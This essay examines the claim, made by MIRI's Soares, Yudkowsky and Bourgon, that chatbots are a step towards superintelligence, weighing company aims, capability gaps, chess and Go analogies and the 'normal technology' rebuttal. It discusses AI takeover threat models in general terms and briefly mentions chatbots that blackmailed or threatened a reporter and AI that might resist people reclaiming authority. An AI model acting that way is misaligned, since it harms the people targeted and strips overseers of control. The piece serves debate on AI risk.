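# Chatbots as a Step towards Superintelligence: The Claimed Differences and the Dispute over the Route

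## What does it mean to call chatbots a step towards superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) so far beyond human ability that no person or group could compete with it. Nobody is known to have built one. Several of the people who most fear it describe today's chatbots as a step towards it. "Chatbots are a stepping stone," Nate Soares said in Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025), an ABC News interview from that September. He added that the companies "are rushing to build smarter and smarter AIs". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder.

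On the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky answer no to the question in their title, *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* They worry instead about "forthcoming advances in AI" and call chatbots "a pit stop along the way". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, returned to the earlier image in a May 2026 podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, calling chatbots "just a stepping stone" to what the companies ultimately want.

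The two images differ slightly. A walker needs the stepping stone to get across, whereas a pit stop gives a racing driver fuel but isn't part of the track. Much of the critics' dispute is over whether chatbots are a necessary part of the route to superintelligence or only support progress along a route that exists without them.

### How companies make a chatbot

The familiar chatbots start as large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, numbering many billions in the bigger models. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, engineers run text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came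 next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of words.

Predicting text well takes more than memory. As an example, Bourgon told Greenberg that early LLMs, given a short Python program, could often state what it would output. The training text contained programs followed by their results, and a network that had formed something like a crude Python interpreter would predict those results better than one that had not.

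A network that has only been pre-trained continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then on human ratings. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same request, and engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive,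 lists a 2017 experiment of this type among its foundational results. An obvious weakness of the method is that an answer only has to please the raters, and a confident mistake can do that.

A later addition to training does not need human raters. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or software with a set of tests, a program can check the result automatically. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. Nobody has to write an example solution or judge the steps. A system trained this way is no longer only imitating what people have written, and it may learn methods that no person has used.

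An agent can use the same model as a chatbot, with different software around it. With a chatbot, a person writes, the system answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. To make an agent, engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a code runner. The model writes a command, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, perhaps for hundreds of rounds with little human input. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Altman (2025) described a software engineering agent he expected would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He wrote that it would need plenty of supervision and wouldn't have very big ideas of its own, and he asked readers to imagine a million such agents.

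### Superhuman AI and superintelligence

Soares and Yudkowsky define superhuman AI and superintelligence in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page on the site for the book *If Anyone Builds It*. Superhuman AI, as they use the term, has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. It may be only slightly better, and top humans may still win at a few tasks. Superintelligence is superhuman AI that "vastly outstrips human intelligence", to the point where neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. So a superintelligence would outperform physics departments, companies and general staffs, while superhuman AI only has to outperform individuals such as the best physicist.

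They call these definitions "very rough", and for most of the book they use the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters in their story of an AI takeover, which begins with a system only a little smarter than people. They think AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

Superintelligence has no standard definition, as Bourgon acknowledged to Greenberg. He defines it as a system that is better than any human, and probably all humans combined, at every cognitive task. The gap would be more like the one between a person and a mouse than the one between Einstein and the average person. In a 2023 post, discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote of systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". This description relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman himself calls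 "a weakly defined term". OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft also defined it, for their own dealings, as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

*We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, a commentary on the technology site ITWeb, objects that the word "superintelligence" treats speed, recall, reasoning and judgement in unfamiliar situations as one property that can "simply be increased". Soares and Yudkowsky's definition partly avoids this problem because it depends on who wins a contest, not on a quantity inside the machine. Bourgon prefers to set aside the word "intelligence" and talk about the ability to get things done, including by persuasion. But a definition based on winning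 provides no scale for systems that still lose, so it can't be used to measure how far a given chatbot is from superintelligence.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls chatbots a stepping stone to superintelligence may be making any of three claims. The first is that AI companies are trying to build something far more capable than chatbots. The second is that a superintelligence would differ from a chatbot in ways that change the danger. The third is that work on chatbots, or the field that produced them, leads to superintelligence. In the three remarks quoted at the start, the speakers were mostly describing the companies' aims, but listeners will tend to hear a claim about the route as well.

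Each claim can be true while the others are false. A company may sincerely aim at superintelligence but take a route that doesn't lead there, or it may pursue superintelligence without selling chatbots. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading scientists, left in 2024 to found what he called a "straight-shot superintelligence lab". Maginative's *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI* puts the lab's first big round of funding at $1 billion. The lab has the same aim but no chatbot business, though it may use the same methods. Conversely, a firm that only wanted to sell office assistants could keep improving them until they surpassed every human at everything, which would make the claim about route true and the claim about aims false. As for the claim about difference, Yudkowsky has worked on smarter-than-human AI since 2001 and Soares since 2013, long before ChatGPT. They argue that such a system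 would be dangerous whether or not LLMs lead to it, and they say they don't know whether LLMs will.

The claims about difference and route are in tension, however, because what we learn from one system applies to another only as far as the two are alike. If a superintelligence would be essentially a much more capable chatbot, we can use trends in chatbot performance to help estimate when it might arrive, and the behaviour of chatbots to help predict how it might act. But then it is harder to argue that the danger is of a new kind. If a superintelligence would be profoundly different, the danger may well be new, but today's chatbots are a poor guide to that danger and to how superintelligence might be reached.

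Good Morning America reported Soares's view that superintelligent AI could be fundamentally different from the chatbots people use. It also quoted him on chatbots that had threatened a reporter or engaged in blackmail. He can consistently treat these incidents as a warning about superintelligence if both kinds of system are made the same way. Companies "grow" these systems by training and do not write their behaviour line by line, so a failure to control a weak system is a warning about a strong one made by the same process. This inference is reasonable but narrow. It supports worry about training as a method of building minds, but gives very little support to a forecast that chatbots will turn into superintelligences.

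Superintelligence could be very different from chatbots and still take few further steps to reach. Soares and Yudkowsky, on If Anyone Builds It, point out that human brains look broadly like chimpanzee brains, only three to four times larger, but only humans build rockets. Perhaps a little more scale would produce a similar jump in AI. But an observer who knew only chimpanzees would have had very weak grounds for predicting rockets.

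### What the companies are trying to build

The claim about aims is the easiest of the three to check, and OpenAI's statements clearly support it. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was beginning to aim past AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and added, "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future." In June he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. That December, in OpenAI's *Ten years*, he wrote that in ten more years the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence". His account of ChatGPT's origins is also consistent with the claim. He says that it began in 2022 as a demonstration, built because developers enjoyed talking to the underlying model, and that the founders had expected to do research and had no idea they would need to become a product company.

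For the other companies, the evidence is somewhat weaker than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest. They write that the companies "aren't setting out to make chatbots" but "superintelligences". Of the statements they quote in support, only Altman's contains the word. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. By the website's own definitions, that is superhuman AI, which falls short of a system no human group can compete with. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, answered "No, not an uncontrolled one". Meta does use the word in the name of its Meta Superintelligence Labs.

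Even Altman may not mean the same thing by superintelligence as Bourgon does. Altman writes of "superintelligent tools" that are cheap and widely available, in a decade when people will still love their families and swim in lakes. A tool that everyone owns is hard to reconcile with a being as far above us as we are above mice. The companies have said clearly that they want something well beyond a chatbot, but it is less clear that they all want what MIRI fears.

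Spending is better evidence than talk in one respect, because talk costs nothing. In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each announced plans to spend $75 billion to $100 billion on AI data centres that year, by Soares and Yudkowsky's count, and Meta offered individual researchers as much as $200 million. Spending has grown since. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The company has also agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

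The totals are consistent with the claim about aims but are weak evidence for it, because a data centre that trains a successor can also serve paying customers. Anthropic's revenue for the same half-year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and a firm growing at that rate would need a great many chips even if it only wanted to sell its existing product. Altman has also made a commercial case for more computing power, calling it "the literal key to increasing revenue".

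Anthropic's plan for its money suggests that it wants more than a better chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviewed the company's prospectus in his newsletter (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. On his reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. According to Daily Sabah (*OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*), OpenAI also treats this stage as a goal and predicted in June 2026 that it would come by March 2028.

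OpenAI has also come close to laying out the steps from chatbots to superintelligence. In July 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that the company had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the document's short definitions, and the table adds Bloomberg's fuller definitions where available.

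| Level | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving, on a par with a person who has a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions, for several days, on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation |

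Executives told employees that OpenAI was at level 1 and about to reach level 2. Altman's later posts follow the same order: reasoning models in January 2025, agents during 2025, and, he guessed, systems with "novel insights" in 2026.

The scale confirms that OpenAI saw chatbots as the first level of a longer progression, but Sharon Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the upper levels already describe superintelligence without using the word. OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence lends this some support, because in it Altman and his colleagues imagined AI that did as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations, which is close to level 5. More important for the claim about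 the route, the scale ranks abilities without arguing that the technique behind level 1 can reach level 5. Bloomberg's report also described the scale as a work in progress.

### The marketing objection

All of this relies on the companies' own statements, which many critics think are marketing. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who told the BBC that the companies' warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In June 2026, when the two companies had just taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told reporters that their talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of spreading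 fear to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, Daily Sabah reports.

Bourgon does not find this compelling. He asked Greenberg for another case in which the makers of a powerful technology advertised it by saying that it might kill everyone. A company seeking investors could talk about profits, or about the power its technology would give to governments, without mentioning extinction. Talk of extinction attracts regulators, and the companies' lobbyists seem to him to be working hard to keep them away. Most of the people now running the companies also held these views before they had anything to sell.

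The reply about advertising is the weakest of these, because frightening people can be good business. An opinion column, The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, cites research going back to the 1940s that found speakers persuade educated or sceptical audiences better when they admit weaknesses in their case. It also recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous to release, then released it, and gained mostly mystique. The point about early beliefs is much stronger, because marketing cannot explain what people said before there was a product. It also matters that the stepping-stone argument comes from MIRI, which sells no AI and wants the companies to stop.

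Anthropic's prospectus offers a partial test of the claim that talk of doom attracts capital, since a company that believed this would emphasize doom to investors. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times reports, but the warning appears in more than 90 pages of risk factors, a section where companies routinely list what might go wrong. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" (thezvi), while Mint describes a suggested market of $40 trillion, the estimated value of the world's knowledge work. This evidence covers only one company's filing and relies partly on one commentator's reading, but it suggests that Anthropic courts investors mainly with the prospect of AI doing knowledge work.

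More recent critics no longer call the warnings insincere. Michael Serazio, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), argues that an honest warning can still work as advertising, "intentional or not", because a technology that could end civilisation can presumably also handle everyday tasks such as email. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that the Anthropic insiders who talk of extinction mean it. He nevertheless applies the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it.

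This version is more plausible, but it is compatible with the claim that the companies are trying to build superintelligence. People who sincerely believe they are building one are trying to build one, whatever effect their belief has on the share price. Seymour mainly disputes the belief itself. He argues that an LLM is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the alarm depends on mistaking a regularity in its output for a purpose inside it. The companies' sincerity is not evidence against this argument. If he is right, they are aiming at something that their methods cannot produce, or that would not be dangerous in the way MIRI expects.

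## What could a superintelligence do that a chatbot cannot?

The danger MIRI expects starts with a gap in ability. MIRI describes most of this gap in *The Problem*, an introduction to its case that Rob Bensinger and several colleagues wrote in 2025. Bourgon and the book's website add the rest. According to these sources, a superintelligence would reason more deeply than any human, think faster, run in many copies, remember more, rewrite itself, and be better at strategy and persuasion.

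These comparisons are mostly with people, however, and chatbots already beat people on several of them. A chatbot writes faster than anyone can type, its maker runs thousands of copies at once, and a person would need many lifetimes to read its training text. Fewer things would therefore separate a superintelligence from a chatbot than from a person.

### Speed, copies and memory

MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This doesn't make a computer think ten million times faster, because a brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel and a large network needs billions of operations to produce one word. In *The Problem*, MIRI uses a much smaller factor to describe a superintelligence, asking readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In a week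 they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 190 years, which MIRI rounds up to two hundred years of scientific progress.

Thinking is only part of scientific progress, as MIRI concedes. A car that goes 100 times faster won't get the groceries home 100 times sooner, because of traffic and time in the shop. Suppose a share f of a research project's time goes to experiments that no amount of thinking can speed up. If everything else runs 10,000 times faster, the whole project runs 1/(f + (1 − f)/10,000) times faster. That is only about 10 times faster if f is 10%, and about 99 times faster if f is 1%.

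MIRI's reply is, in effect, that clever researchers would shrink f. Google's programmers test several designs a day because testing takes little time or money, whereas designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations. A superintelligence could plan and simulate all its work as carefully as the probe designers do, and it could favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. Both ideas are sensible, but the advantage depends on how small f can get, which nobody knows for most sciences.

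A superintelligence could be copied easily. Training is expensive, but the trained network is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and educate. Bourgon told Greenberg that a shortage of people who can do a certain kind of work often limits what companies and countries can achieve, and that a great deal would become possible without this limit. Chatbots can be copied too, but each copy mostly answers one person's questions, while the copies of a superintelligence could work on a single plan. They would also share blind spots, so on a problem that one copy gets wrong, a million copies may be less useful than ten experts who disagree.

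Unlike a chatbot, a superintelligence would be able to learn from its own experience as people do. Chatbots hold far more facts than people, but they have little episodic memory, or memory of particular events they have been through. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so unless the surrounding software saves notes, it carries nothing it learned into the next conversation. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest on the If Anyone Builds It website that a new algorithm might let AI learn from experience about as efficiently as a person, while still memorising the entire internet.

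### Depth, self-modification and persuasion

According to the same page, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the page was written in mid-2025, was probably less general at reasoning than a child. It had "plausibly memorized a vastly greater volume of shallower patterns", while a child "plausibly uses deeper mental gears". In arithmetic, for example, a pupil who has memorised a thousand sums can answer those and guess at similar ones, but a pupil who knows how to carry can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

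Even the proponents think chatbots do more than memorise. Bourgon thinks early LLMs formed a crude Python interpreter, which would be a small gear of this sort. So depth looks like a difference of degree, but Soares and Yudkowsky say they don't know whether a little more scale would be enough or whether the networks behind ChatGPT are "too shallow" for general reasoning, in which case the remedy might be one new algorithm or four. They also give no test for telling a deep gear from a large enough stock of shallow patterns. This uncertainty matters more than any other on the list, because a system that reasons badly will only produce more bad answers if it is fast and widely copied.

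Self-modification is a clearer difference in kind. People can learn, but they can't enlarge their brains. MIRI observes that the birth canal held back the evolution of bigger human brains, because it could widen only so far before it interfered with walking. By contrast, it says, engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Chatbots are also digital, but it is their engineers who redesign them. A system that took over this work would have an ability that neither people nor chatbots have, and its improvements might speed up further improvements.

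But a system that can alter its own parameters may not know which ones to alter. MIRI stresses that engineers can't say why a modern AI makes a given choice. A system that understood itself no better than its engineers do would face the same billions of unlabelled numbers, and would have to improve itself by their methods, such as another long training run.

On persuasion, Greenberg objected to Bourgon that the smartest people don't run the world. Bourgon replied that charm and mathematical talent may be separate in humans because of how human minds are built, and that an AI need not face the same trade-off. He has also seen awkward people become more charismatic by working at it, so the separation is incomplete even in humans. Chatbots can already argue a case and suggest a strategy. To use these skills for its own ends, a system would also have to pursue a goal over a long period, and the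 claim that an AI could do that is separate from the claim about persuasion.

### Chimpanzees, mice and ants

The comparison with chimpanzees is an argument that a difference of degree, in this case brain size, can produce a difference of kind. Humans build rockets, and chimpanzees don't build even crude ones. If AI made a similar jump, people who were watching only the size of the networks would get little warning. But this is a single case, and brain size can't be the whole explanation, since elephants have much larger brains than humans and don't build rockets.

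Bourgon illustrates how large the gap would be by comparing humans facing a superintelligence to a mouse or an ant facing humans. A mouse can't work out what a trap is for. He also describes a people who have never seen a gun watching a European ship arrive. They reason that so few sailors can't be a threat, which would be correct if the sailors had only spears. The weaker side may misjudge its chances because it has never imagined the method that will defeat it.

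Neither picture gives a reason to expect a gap of that size. The mouse illustrates Bourgon's definition of superintelligence but doesn't show whether anyone can build one. Animals are also mixed evidence about what happens to the weaker side. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to, but have failed to get rid of mice and ants despite a lot of effort.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

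Proponents can't say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and they don't think they need to. Only someone who played as well as Stockfish, the leading chess program, could predict its every move, but a spectator can safely bet on it against any human without knowing what it will play next.

*Just how good are modern chess computers*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, makes a similar point by comparing levels of chess skill to children of different ages playing football. A five-year-old beats a toddler almost every time, unless a cloud distracts him or a bee stings him. An eight-year-old beats the five-year-old, and a twelve-year-old from the school team easily beats both. We can predict the winner without knowing who will score or how.

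In chess, the Elo system predicts a player's expected score from the two players' ratings, without using any information about their moves. The expected score of player A against player B is E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)), where Ra and Rb are their ratings and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players each expect 0.5. If A leads by 400 rating points, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If A leads by 800, the exponent is −2 and E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect to score about nine points at the smaller gap and one at the larger.

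*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, lists the highest human rating on record as 2882 and the best program's rating as 3558 by July 2020. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 676 points means the program would be expected to score about 98% of the points against the human. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs.

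Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, extends the comparison to everything people do. "The world is a larger chess board", he says in a passage that MIRI quotes, and at some point machines may be making better moves on it than we are. But Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and no AI has a record of contests with humanity, so giving a superintelligence an 800-point lead assumes that it would win.

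Chess players start with equal forces, but extra material can make up for less skill, up to a point. When computers first overtook the human champions, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give the humans the advantage again, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. The programs have improved since, and can now give away about 2.4 pawns. In a contest with AI, humanity would begin with nearly all of the material, including the armies, the power stations and the chips that the AI runs on.

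MIRI thinks real life favours the stronger side even more than chess does, because it offers many more moves. Defenders could prepare for a hundred kinds of attack and miss the one that came. The attacker could also try several plans at once and would need only one to work. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a hundred attempts at 1% each give about 63%. Takeover attempts would hardly be independent, however, because the first public failure would put everyone on guard.

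Chess also differs from the real world in that a program has an exact model of the board and can quickly try out millions of continuations. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that markets, societies and ecosystems react to anyone who tries to steer them. Some systems are also computationally irreducible, which means that no shortcut can predict them faster than letting them run. A superintelligence would face these limits just as human planners do, but it could still plan better than they do, as some weather forecasters beat others even though weather is chaotic. The objection makes it more likely that humans would win a conflict with a superintelligence, but gives little reason to expect that they would.

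### Would AI stop at human level?

MIRI argues in its essay that "there isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." Human brains evolved under constraints such as the size of the birth canal, and people fall far short of what is possible in core scientific skills such as mental arithmetic. When computers take over a task, they generally end up doing it much better than people. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists.

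Chess strongly supports the claim that ability can go far beyond the human level, but it counts against the claim that AI will pass through the human range quickly. A program was playing at about beginner's level by 1957, according to a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the highest computer rating didn't pass the highest human rating until 2006.

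The later history of chess programs has better data. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins with the top program of 1984, rated 1631, slightly above the average player's 1500. Programs took about two decades to go from decent amateur to better than the human champion, a level they reached in 2005. They gained roughly 650 more points by 2020, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit.

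MIRI's example is Go, a board game that was much harder for computers. Within a year, it says, AI went from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, then learned the game by playing itself and surpassed every human in three days. Professionals, however, occupy only the top end of the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached top-level play in 2017. AlphaGo Zero's three days were a single training run that followed decades of research on how to write such a program.

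Progress was faster in image classification, where a program identifies what a photograph shows. According to AI Impacts (2020), programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
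| Image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Yet MIRI also writes that "As soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)", it vastly outstrips any human at X. Even people who share MIRI's fear of an AI takeover say this is false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising a dog in a picture, where the progress from basic ability to vastly outstripping humans took years or decades or is still under way.

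A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence exaggerates and argued more weakly that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, the humans usually can't keep up for more than a few years. On this reading, being able to do X means doing it well enough to replace a skilled person. The image classifiers of 2012 made too many mistakes for a job that required an error rate below 10%. Those of 2015 could do the job more quickly and cheaply than any person, so an employer hiring for that job would have seen a sudden change even though the research had advanced gradually.

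The weaker version fits the record much better and keeps the point that people aren't near the top of the range. But it affects the rest of MIRI's argument, because if AI of roughly human ability exists for several years before superintelligence, the world gets a warning. Researchers can study those systems for signs of trouble and use them to work on safety. One critic thinks that three such years would make a takeover about three times less likely, but still puts the overall chance at around 35%. MIRI's side answers that practice on a weak system doesn't prepare anyone for the first system strong enough to take over. Both sides are guessing, but the history of chess and Go gives MIRI no grounds for leaving out the intermediate years.

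### Does intelligence bring power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and describe a future with advanced AI in which people and organisations stay in control. They argue that what matters about a technology is how much power it gives, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Because people can use tools and make other intelligences part of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

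*AI as Normal Technology* argues that accumulated tools and knowledge have already made modern humans "superintelligent" compared with our pre-technological ancestors, even though our biology has hardly changed. This weakens the chimpanzee comparison, because for most of human history people with brains like ours built no rockets either. The comparison still has some force, however, because chimpanzees had just as much time and accumulated very little.

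In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that the dispute centers on whether a more capable model automatically becomes more powerful. Kapoor argued in a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment podcast that it does not, because even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world. When he and Narayanan restated their thesis that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they aimed to offer an alternative to the "exceptionalism" of the superintelligence worldview.

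AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's theses, including the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that some rankings of intelligence are possible even though it has many dimensions, since a person is more intelligent than a mouse. It also argues that powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people. Finally, it argues that if AI is always compared with a human using AI, every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human, so the AI can never come out ahead.

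After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. According to the post, the human became useless to the team around 2013. If so, "humans with AI" may describe a partnership in which the AI makes all the decisions.

Something similar could happen in a company. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI. The executive would keep the legal authority and could take the decisions back, a real check with no equivalent in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone doesn't confer this authority. But people can give it away to get better results, and whether they could then recover it depends partly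 on whether the AI would resist.

### How much room is there above trained humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at certain important tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. In a passage quoted by a reader on their site, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them. If the best people already perform nearly as well as the unpredictability of events allows, greater intelligence can improve results only slightly.

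*AI is not normal technology* replies that it is easy to mistake the limit of human ability for the limit of what is possible. People's accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. On persuasion, the paper cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. The prediction was about trained people, so this result alone doesn't refute it. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and it would be rash to treat its performance as the most that AI can achieve.

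Sceptics have a better-developed argument about forecasting. Astral Codex Ten describes the case made by Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of predictions of sports results and cinema takings. The study found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. Perhaps the models had already captured most of what anyone could know, and the rest was chance.

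Alexander doubts that this carries over to world events. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable, because people don't want to watch a foregone conclusion. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Good forecasts beat that score by 0.04 in the sports data, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site where most of the questions in the comparison concern geopolitics.

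Alexander then estimates how much better AI could get at forecasting, using a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI beat the best humans by as much as prediction markets beat simple models, it would reach 56. If it gained as much as the best team had gained over ordinary professionals, it would reach 65. A lead equivalent to three pawns in chess would take it to 85. He calls some of the underlying calculations napkin math, and gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the top humans.

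Even the highest of these estimates would only modestly improve the forecast on a single question. Suppose a market of skilled human forecasters gives a 50% chance to something that will happen. On average, the AI at 56 would give it 54%, and the one at 85 would give it 62%. Whether this meaningfully outperforms trained humans is partly a judgment call, and Alexander expects further gains because a better forecaster would also ask better questions and design better policies. But a similar limit on forecasting would also apply to a superintelligence's own plans, since a plan to take over the world includes a forecast of how people will respond.

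## Would a superintelligence pursue goals in a way chatbots do not?

Ability alone would not make a system try to take over the world. It could have every ability discussed so far, from speed to persuasion, and still do nothing until someone asked it a question. MIRI instead expects a superintelligence to push stubbornly towards particular outcomes, and gives this as a key reason for its pessimism.

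Much of the danger of a system depends on who acts on its output. A person can refuse to carry out what a chatbot suggests, but an agent's bad plan may take effect before anybody has read it. Someone who runs a chatbot's code without reading it loses this protection too. That user can start reading the code again, however, while an agent that waited for approval at each of several hundred steps would lose most of its usefulness.

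### From long tasks to goals

MIRI's argument starts from what it takes to finish a long project in a world full of surprises. Suppose a project has 200 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. A system that carries on after an error without fixing it has a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of getting the whole project right. If it notices each failure and retries the step once, at the same odds, it fails a step only once in 10,000 times, and that chance rises to 0.9999^200, or about 98%. Real errors are harder to notice and undo, but the example shows why even a small ability to recover from them matters so much over a long project.

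According to MIRI, a superintelligence needs the skill to foresee obstacles and adapt to them, and a disposition to keep going without getting distracted or losing motivation. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, which doesn't require feelings or human-like desires. On this definition, solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

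MIRI cites the chess program Stockfish as a machine that already behaves this way. It keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. When its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and it prepares for obstacles many moves ahead.

People who say ChatGPT doesn't seem to have goals also tend to say it is bad at long projects, such as large engineering work or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks they may be overlooking a common cause. If so, chatbots will seem to have goals once they become good at long projects, and companies have a strong commercial incentive to make them so. MIRI sees an early sign of this in OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that planned more than earlier LLMs and also acted more tenaciously.

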